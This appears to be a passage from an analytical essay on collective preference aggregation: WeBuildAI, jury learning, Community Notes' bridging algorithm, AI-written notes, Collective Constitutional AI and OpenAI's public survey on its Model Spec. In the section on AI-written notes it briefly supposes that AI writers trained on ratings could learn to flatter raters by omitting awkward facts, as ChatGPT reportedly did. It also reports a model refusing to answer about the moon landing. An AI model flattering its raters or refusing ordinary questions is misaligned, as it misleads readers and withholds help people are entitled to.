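For the 14 participants whose figures *WeBuildAI* reports, the learned models matched 83 percent of people's new answers on average, and the written rules matched 78 percent. Some models did poorly. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56 percent of her answers, barely better than guessing, while her written rules matched 80 percent. Noothigattu and colleagues cite this project as evidence that people who answer 100 comparisons can get models with roughly 90 percent accuracy. Half of the 14 learned models reached that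 level.

Accuracy was not everyone's main concern. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, which matched 76 percent of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90 percent. He believed that policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers, so a model that predicted them more accurately would have represented his views less well.

When a donation arrives, every model ranks all possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. A human dispatcher then sees the top twelve and makes the final choice, an arrangement almost all participants liked. To test the voting system, the researchers ran it on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

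| Measure | Dispatchers | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20 percent of the donations instead of 5 percent. More equal shares alone don't show that the voting worked, since choosing recipients at random lowered inequality even more, to 32. It is more impressive that the system sent food to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. However, the simulation included only some of the practical limits dispatchers faced. The researchers also didn't compare the vote with a formula written by the charity alone, which might have done as well.

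Taking part also changed what people thought. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing his rules that size should not matter. An employee who had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives learned that many did not. She suspected the charity had been hearing mainly from volunteers who complained.

### A jury of predicted annotators

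Annotators often disagree about whether an online comment is toxic, and a standard classifier trained on their labels learns to follow the majority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, and the platform's operator decides which kinds of annotators count.

The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from a pool of 17,280 people, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9 percent of the time. The model combines a comment's text with the annotator's demographic groups and individual rating habits.

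A standard classifier's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.90 points. A version given only their race, gender and politics was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. Group information therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so one typical member would poorly represent a whole group. The full model's errors were also more even across groups. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 points to 0.65.

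The operator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit that description and averages the predicted ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages, and a verdict of 1 or more means toxic.

The researchers asked 18 content moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The moderators gave non-White annotators a share of jury seats 2.9 times as large as their share of annotators in the original data. On average, 13.6 percent of the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's. Annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2 percent on the others.

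The 13.6 percent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. Gordon and colleagues compared a new kind of model using the moderators' juries with an old kind of model using the original annotators, so the change of model would have altered some verdicts even if the mix of people had stayed the same. They could have separated the two effects by also running the new model with a jury that matched the original annotators.

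The annotators also rated how toxic a comment was, not whether a platform should remove it. Someone may find a comment vile and still think that adults should be free to post it. The platform still has to decide what to do with comments that a jury finds toxic, and Gordon and colleagues warn that companies could use juries to avoid responsibility for such policies.

### Answers that change, and models that are too simple

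All three systems assume that a person's answers reveal a fairly settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw the same six pairs each time, mixed in with other pairs. The researchers varied the order of the patients and of their details to make the repetition harder to notice.

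On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time. In the larger study, of 82 participants, they did so about 1 percent of the time or less on uncontroversial pairs. Accidental choices don't explain the difference, because that study asked people to confirm every choice and they went back to change it in under 2 percent of cases. People were less consistent when they found a decision difficult or took longer to make it. Models fitted to different sessions also made significantly different predictions, so a person's model depends partly on which day they answered.

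Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of this noise cancels out across many voters, which is often true. If 60 percent of people usually favour one patient and everyone departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time, that patient still gets 57 percent of the votes. Boerstler and colleagues measured the consistency of individuals, not of the group's decisions, so their results don't contradict the reply. But errors don't cancel out if they lean in one direction. One employee of the food charity favoured short drives when she compared pairs, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and favoured poor areas when she wrote general rules. If the form of the question affects most people in the same way, adding more voters won't remove the bias.

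Even a consistent person may reason in a way that a weighted sum cannot express. Suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine thinks a car should always spare someone who is crossing legally, however many jaywalkers die. A model with a weight of 5 for legality and 1 for each life would spare seven jaywalkers over one person crossing legally. A larger weight for legality only raises the number of jaywalkers needed to outweigh one legal pedestrian. Similarly, some of the food charity's participants rejected their learned models because the models used rules the participants disagreed with, such as giving steadily more credit to larger organisations.

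Lee and colleagues tried more complicated models, including neural networks and decision trees, but weighted sums predicted people's answers best. This is a good reason to use weighted sums when each person answers only a hundred or so questions. It is weaker evidence that people reason this way, because complicated models usually need more data. Letting people write their own rules is a better remedy than using a more complicated model, but it takes hours of each participant's time and would be hard to offer to 1.3 million people.

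Before anyone votes, designers also choose which facts the voters can consider and the models can use. The Moral Machine described victims by gender and profession, so a car could learn to value a doctor's life above a homeless person's if its voters did. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the choice of features may be contentious. They also say that their system should apply only after technical and legal ways of deciding have failed, and they hope to add ethical principles later. Lee and colleagues left out recipients' addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the race, gender or age of the people served.

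### Who gets a model

The people most affected by a decision may have no model at all. Noothigattu and colleagues weighted all Moral Machine visitors equally, but those visitors were not a random sample of the people whom self-driving cars might hit. The food charity's models left out the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. The researchers planned to include food pantry clients later, but someone who depends on a pantry may judge a delivery differently from the pantry's director.

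The people who had models had unequal votes, since all but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. The average of their suggestions gave the charity's employees 46 percent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Since only three employees took part, each had more than eight times as much influence as a donor. Donors accepted a small share because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most.

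Jury learning gives this power to the operator. Suppose the model predicts that women would give a comment an average rating of 1.4 and men 0.7. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.05 and calls the comment toxic, but a jury of five women and seven men averages 0.99 and doesn't. An operator could keep changing the jury's makeup until it produced the result they wanted. The software includes a tool that finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Gordon and colleagues intended it to show how much a decision depends on the jury, but an operator could just as easily use it to manipulate the verdict.

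They accept that an operator could exclude a relevant group or select racist jurors. Their main reply is that every classifier already has a jury, even if its designers may never have examined it. The annotators in their data were 74 percent White, and a standard classifier would have learned from that mix. They propose that operators publish the composition of their juries, let the public try out alternatives and allow affected people to challenge the selection, as lawyers can in an American court.

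The reply is convincing about standard classifiers, since an open choice is easier to criticise than a hidden one. But the method doesn't require an operator to publish anything, and critics couldn't learn from disclosure alone which jury is right. Most of the moderators wanted to give more seats to groups that the comments targeted. Others might prefer a jury that mirrors the platform's users or the country, and we can't use predicted ratings to decide between these principles.

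### Language models as stand-ins for voters

A language model can predict a person's vote from a description of them, without using any of their past answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a way to test such predictions. The model receives a survey respondent's profile, including age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and predicts how the respondent voted. Because its answers vary, the researchers can ask several times and keep the most common answer. They then compare the predictions with the votes respondents reported, both for each person and for each racial or ethnic group as a whole.

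Both checks are necessary, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose 60 of 100 people vote for party A and 40 for party B. A model that gets 20 voters wrong on each side predicts only 60 votes correctly, but its overall result is exactly right. A second model wrongly assigns 20 B supporters to A and gets everyone else right. It predicts 80 votes correctly, but its overall result is a landslide of 80 to 20. Asking the second model several times and taking the majority answer for each person would not help if it made the same mistakes each time.

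*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) relies on errors cancelling out in this way. It cites benchmarks in which language models predict individuals' survey answers with only 30 to 40 percent accuracy, and argues that the totals can still be accurate if the errors for different parties are sufficiently uncorrelated. It also suggests that elections may be an unusually easy test, because people discuss them so much online that a model's training data probably covers how age and education relate to voting. Far fewer people have written about how a town should distribute surplus food, so success at predicting elections is weak evidence that a model could stand in for voters on such a question.

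Accurate totals help estimate what a population prefers, but they don't give each person a representative. A model that knows only Ruth's age and education will predict that she agrees with others of the same age and education. Most of jury learning's improvement came from individuals' own ratings, which suggests how much accuracy a model loses without them. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) likewise found that models of individuals predicted kidney decisions better than models of groups.

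Some researchers therefore train language models on what particular people have said. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), a model stands in for one member of a group that is looking for a statement it can agree on. The model learns to write the critique that this person would have made. A critique can include reasons, which a weighted sum cannot. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins" that help citizens explore and express their preferences in more detail than an election allows. It also considers building them for political parties from their speeches, votes and policy documents.

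A digital twin that helps Ruth work out her own view is much safer than one that votes for her, because she can correct it before it affects anyone else. The food charity's participants had a similar safeguard, since they could see their models' mistakes and choose a different model. But when a language model represents someone based on a survey profile, that person may not know the model exists.

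## Community Notes and agreement across camps

Community Notes is the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers called contributors write short notes and rate each other's, and a program decides which notes to show to every user under the post. The program counts real ratings of each note, whereas the food charity's system counted predicted votes. It also models each rater to keep that rater's leanings out of the result.

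Twitter started the project in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a large or well-organised group could satisfy on its own. In March 2022, the company announced a form of bridging, in which notes would need support from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

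### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm they developed at Twitter. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The program predicts each rating with a sum:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, and leniency is how far one rater departs from it. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The product of the two viewpoints raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways, so this last term captures the partisan part of a rating.

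The program starts with a table of who rated what and searches for the numbers that best reproduce it. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes alike, without anyone labeling them as left or right.

X decides whether to publish a note based on its helpfulness score. In 2022, a note appeared if it scored at least 0.40, and the program classed it as "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed hidden and needed more ratings. Community Notes fits a sum similar to the one in Gmail's Priority Inbox, but discards the personal part when deciding what to publish.

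Training also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for the baseline, leniency and helpfulness as for the viewpoints. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and only what is left counts towards a note's helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this cautious approach because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than failing to publish a good one.

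The program then drops unreliable raters and runs again. Raters stay in only if they matched the provisional verdict on at least 66 percent of certain early ratings, and people who write notes must meet further conditions. These filters removed about half of the raters. They exclude careless people, but also anyone whose honest judgement keeps differing from the provisional verdict.

X has since added more rules. According to its March 2025 documentation, every note waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, and up to 180 minutes if another model predicts that it will soon lose its "helpful" status. The rating model still determines the final outcome.

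### Two notes under one post

Suppose a bookmaker posts that most of its customers win. One contributor writes a note attacking the bookmaker for preying on the poor. Another writes a note linking to the company's accounts, which show that most customers lose. Ten critics of gambling, including Paul, and ten defenders of it rate both notes. All ten critics and none of the defenders rate the first note helpful, while seven people in each camp rate the second helpful.

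Let the baseline be 0.2, everyone's leniency zero, the critics' viewpoint +1 and the defenders' −1, and ignore the penalties for now. The attack then gets a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of +0.5:

critics: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

defenders: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

The note about the accounts gets a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of zero, so the predicted rating is 0.7 for both camps. With a threshold of 0.40, only that note appears.

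A majority vote would make the same choice here, by 70 percent to 50 percent. The two rules make different choices when one camp is larger. The table adds 50 more critics who rate in the same proportions as the first ten.

| | Attack on the bookmaker | Link to the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings, 10 critics and 10 defenders | 50% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings, 60 critics and 10 defenders | 86% | 70% |
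| Helpfulness score in both cases | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the extra critics, a simple majority would publish both notes. Birdwatch's old 84 percent rule would publish the attack and hide the accounts. The bridging scores don't change, because the critics' viewpoint already explains why they like the attack.

In this example, the score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.2, so each camp counts equally however many of its members rate the note. Neither camp has a veto. The attack would reach 0.40 if just two of the ten defenders found it helpful. The approval a note needs also depends on how lenient the raters are. If everyone's leniency were 0.2, a note would need average approval of 80 percent, and neither note would appear.

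The penalties matter most when one camp hasn't voted. If ten critics have rated the attack helpful and no defender has rated it, the program has to divide a gap of 0.8 between the baseline and their ratings into viewpoint and helpfulness. The split with the smallest penalty puts five times as much on viewpoint as on helpfulness, which leaves the note with a helpfulness of about 0.13. The note stays hidden until some defenders rate it, whereas Gmail's complaint limit treats silence as approval.

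### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing Twitter users potentially misleading tweets, with or without a note. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, notes chosen by bridging made readers 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the 84 percent rule. In a larger survey the following April, notes chosen by bridging made readers 26 percent less likely to agree. The April figure is safer to rely on because the researchers had used the December survey to choose among several algorithms.

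Notes selected by bridging also had wider appeal than those selected by the baseline methods. Perceived helpfulness was about 3 percentage points higher among Democrats and 10 points higher among Republicans. Still, in April nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans. Even when contributors from both sides agree on a note, they may not represent the wider public on either side.

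In a separate experiment during ordinary use, Twitter showed notes to some users and withheld them from others. Those who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the post. This is strong evidence because Twitter assigned people at random, and errors in recording who had seen a note probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

The effect on the people who write misleading posts seems weaker. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts got a visible note with users whose similar posts had notes that never appeared, using about 58,000 posts. It found no detectable fall in misleading posts afterwards.

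Published notes have mostly been accurate where researchers have checked them. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites independent research that found high agreement between published notes and professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, makes the weaker claim that this holds in at least some domains.

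### The notes nobody sees

Most notes are never published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025 and their 135 million ratings. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 12 percent were published, 3 percent were judged unhelpful, and the other 85 percent never got a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the published share had been broadly declining since May 2024.

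Notes also arrive late. In early 2025, half of the published notes appeared more than 15 hours after the original post, although half appeared within 5 hours of being written. Much of the delay therefore comes before anyone writes a note. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 in response to criticism of such delays.

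Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's main concern is which notes go missing. They compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The figure for notes about scams was much higher, at 39 percent. The researchers conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content by design, because it publishes only notes that both camps accept. Their reasoning is sound, but the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this rule. Election notes may also be worse on average, since partisans have more reason to write bad ones, and the comparison did not adjust for quality.

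### Notes written by AI

In 2025 X began letting developers run AI programs that write notes, which human contributors rate like any others. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. Among political notes, it published 15.8 percent of those written by AI and 5.7 percent of those written by humans.

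*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts, because AI writers might have picked easier posts. The researchers ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by humans. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored significantly higher. The researchers were testing their own system, but the ratings came from ordinary contributors.

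If better-written notes can gain approval from both camps on the same post, some of the disagreement is about wording and sourcing rather than facts. R Street found that raters praised AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone. Poor writing therefore partly explains why so few political notes are published, and X could publish more of them without lowering its threshold.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of notes shown by 86 percent. Most published AI notes were on posts for which no human had proposed a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that in February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which its chatbot Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

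An AI writer trained on the community's ratings could learn to please its raters, as ChatGPT did. Pleasing both camps is harder than flattering one person, because the camps want different things, but the AI might manage it by leaving out awkward facts.

### Meta's version

Meta adopted the idea in 2025 for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says the feature is fully available only in the United States, where the company has ended its professional fact-checking programme. Contributors in 16 Latin American countries are testing it. A contributor's ratings start to count after the first ten, and a note doesn't limit how widely a post can spread.

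Meta's page gives no figures on how many notes appear or how accurate they are. In an opinion on extending the feature to other countries, the Oversight Board said it had not evaluated how well notes work in the United States. The evidence from X may not carry over to Meta, because Meta's contributors are different people and, in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta describes a score that combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus.

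The decision to drop fact-checkers may also weaken the notes themselves, because contributors will have less to cite if fewer organisations produce fact-checks. On X, 21.3 percent of American notes that cited professional fact-checks were published, well above the average. Contributors from both camps cited them, though those on the left did so more.

### Whether this is a collective judgement

Community Notes has a better claim to represent a group than a count of spam reports, because contributors know that their ratings help decide what everyone sees. They are also asked to rate whether a note is helpful, not whether they like it. Someone who defends gambling may dislike a note that cites a bookmaker's accounts but still admit that it helps readers understand the post.

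Many contributors don't separate the two questions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the viewpoint scale, and about 95 percent of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other. The main attraction of bridging is that it doesn't require raters to be fair, but it does require enough of them to sometimes agree with the other camp. Asking whether a note is helpful is also slightly different from asking whether X should show it to everyone. A note can be accurate and informative but still not needed, and raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

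A single viewpoint scale can also hide other divisions. Suppose the three people in each camp who rejected the note about the accounts are all recovering gamblers, who think that any discussion of winning odds tempts people back. Approval is still 70 percent in both camps, so the program publishes the note, just as it would if the dissenters had nothing in common. A rule that requires agreement between critics and defenders of gambling gives no special protection to a minority spread across both.

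In a small American trial, Wojcik and colleagues kept to one scale because adding a second reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more scales as the programme grew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have since checked 13 countries and found that the scale matched the main political divide in each. In Japan and Brazil, it also reflected attitudes towards elites. This is reassuring about national politics, but a single scale could still miss a divide that matters on one subject and explains little about ratings overall, although X now also uses separate models for some topics.

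Organised groups can distort the result too. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it was rated helpful within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note had lost its helpful status. The magazine found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since notes also lose their status when ordinary ratings come in.

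A camp can hide a note without posing as the other side. If five more defenders of gambling rate the note about the accounts "not helpful", approval in their camp falls from 70 to 47 percent, and the note's score drops from 0.5 to 0.38, just below the threshold. Getting the attack published would take only three extra "helpful" ratings from the defenders' side, but the critics would need accounts with a history of rating like defenders. Bridging therefore protects better against a camp pushing its own note through than against a camp suppressing one.

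X's documentation lists sudden bursts of ratings among the signals that can delay a note. This helps before a note is published, but not after. Meta locks a note's status two weeks after publication, so neither rating campaigns nor corrections can change it after that.

Even an honest agreement between camps can be wrong. Critics and defenders of gambling might share a mistaken belief about how odds work and approve a note that repeats it. Probably more often, one camp rejects a true note and the post stays uncorrected. This helps anyone whose followers will dispute every correction. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the annotated posts by Kamala Harris's campaign account, and about 3 percent of Elon Musk's, received a published note.

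Defenders of the system can reply that agreement was meant to decide which corrections to show, not to define truth, and that a correction is useful only if people believe it. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 percent of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Later studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that people trusted notes more than experts' warnings. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, based on roughly 27,000 notes, accepts that broad agreement can build trust but argues that requiring it leaves some of the most consequential falsehoods unanswered. These findings are a good reason to use notes alongside fact-checkers, as Twitter first intended, but a weak reason to replace fact-checkers.

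They also reply that outsiders can check the system. X publishes the code, notes and ratings, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 percent of the verdicts it tested. No email provider or chatbot company described so far allows anything similar. But being able to check the rule doesn't give people a say in it. X decides how much agreement a note needs, and the rating form has no question about whether the 0.40 threshold is too high.

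## Asking the public what the rules should be

Contributors to Community Notes apply a rule that X wrote. Researchers and AI companies have also tried asking people directly what the rules should be, such as how a chatbot should treat everyone who uses it. This avoids having to infer a collective norm from what people want for themselves, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The wording matters even when people already have a rule and only have to judge whether something breaks it.

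### Judging a fact and judging a violation

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four short rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers, who never saw the rule, said which features an item had, and the researchers recorded a violation if a worker found any of the three. A second group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged every item.

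The first method found more violations under every rule, although the two should logically give the same verdicts. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. When the researchers tested items one by one, the groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals. They differed on only 3.5 percent of the comments, which is no more than chance could produce at the significance threshold used.

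Carelessness could explain part of the gap, since people who labeled features had three chances to report a violation and people who judged the rule had one. If people wrongly tick an absent feature 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of them will tick at least one of three. But that wouldn't explain why people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Missing context doesn't explain the gap either, because a third group was told what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, and their labels still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule.

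Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people want more certainty before calling something a violation when their verdict could harm someone, just as a spam filter needs a high threshold when losing a wanted message would do serious harm. The researchers did not test this explanation.

When models were trained on each set of labels, those trained on the factual labels wrongly called more items violations, as judged by people who had read the rule, and were less accurate overall. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

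Jury learning has the same weakness. A platform that removes every comment its jury calls toxic may be stricter than the annotators would be if asked which comments break its rules.

All the workers came from one online marketplace, so the gap might be smaller or larger among other people. They also weren't asked whether the rules were good, and someone can see that a skirt breaks a dress code while still thinking the dress code is silly.

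### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked people to propose the rules. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and its choices replace many of the human comparisons in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate a constitution much more easily than it can examine the choices of crowdworkers.

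The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match for race, and they excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The instructions told them that the result would become rules for training a chatbot, so they knew they were deciding for other people.

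They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.) Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the researchers scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

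They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which requires about 85 percent agreement in each group. A statement that 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.57 and fail, even though 83 percent of all voters supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the formula gives the smaller group considerable protection. Like bridging, though, it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups.

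The researchers made many choices that shaped the finished constitution. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. They then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. That is a sensible reason not to train on it, but the omission makes the constitution an incomplete record of what people wanted.

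Anthropic also chose the cut-off. Its standard constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the public's 95 most widely accepted ideas to keep the two constitutions comparable. They conceded that no "true" threshold existed. Sampling error also affects which statements passed. The 275 surviving statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a result of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so some statements near the cut-off could easily have landed on the other side of it.

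Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the new form weakens the rule because it only tells the model to pick the more respectful of two answers, even if both are disrespectful. The constitution also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

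### How the public's model behaved

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

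| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so even the one significant difference is small. Its direction is also uncertain, because the scores are described as harmlessness in the paper's text but labeled "harmfulness" in its table. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

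In a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that resembled Americans' political views slightly less than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. That fits the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, since people can want a chatbot to be impartial even if they aren't. It would be a poor result for a chatbot meant to share the public's views.

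None of this measures how faithfully the model followed its constitution. Some of its answers fit the public's principles. For example, the public's model explained the evidence for the moon landing, while the standard model refused to answer. But the researchers had designed the prompts to bring out such differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

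### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether the public agreed with the principles in its Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers by their own preference and explained their choices.

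OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, so the participants never had to read the Spec themselves. They agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

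The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's even without the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without it would have shown how much of the agreement was due to the Spec.

OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a language model searched the disagreements for patterns, proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

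OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new version specifies that the content must be for a broad audience and that the same rule applies to every politician, party and campaign.

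OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI declined to allow because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change, saying it needed more research and better safeguards.

Despite its purpose, this survey resembles ordinary preference training more than the Polis vote does, because participants said which answers they liked and OpenAI inferred the rules from that. But they were judging answers to somebody else's question, so they had less reason than Ruth to reward flattery.

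### Asking for the reasons

The same survey also asked people to rate criteria for a good answer and let them add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports these ratings for 986 prompts, with an average of 15 criteria each. A rating of +10 means that the chatbot should certainly do what the criterion describes, and −10 means that it should certainly avoid it. Rating criteria is closer to asking people for a rule than having them compare four answers, because a criterion describes something the chatbot should do or avoid.

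The researchers' scoring formula gives each criterion a weight:

weight = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. If that person gave it 10, its weight is 10. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has the same weight, since 5 times the fourth root of 16 is 10. Letting one enthusiast count as much as 16 people who care moderately is a questionable way to find a rule for everyone.

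Criteria for the same prompt often conflicted. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion required the chatbot to leave out religious commentary and another required it to explain the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For the Senegal prompt, this list included a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context. The researchers warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

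As a check on the scores, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75 percent of pairs, as one would expect if people disagree.

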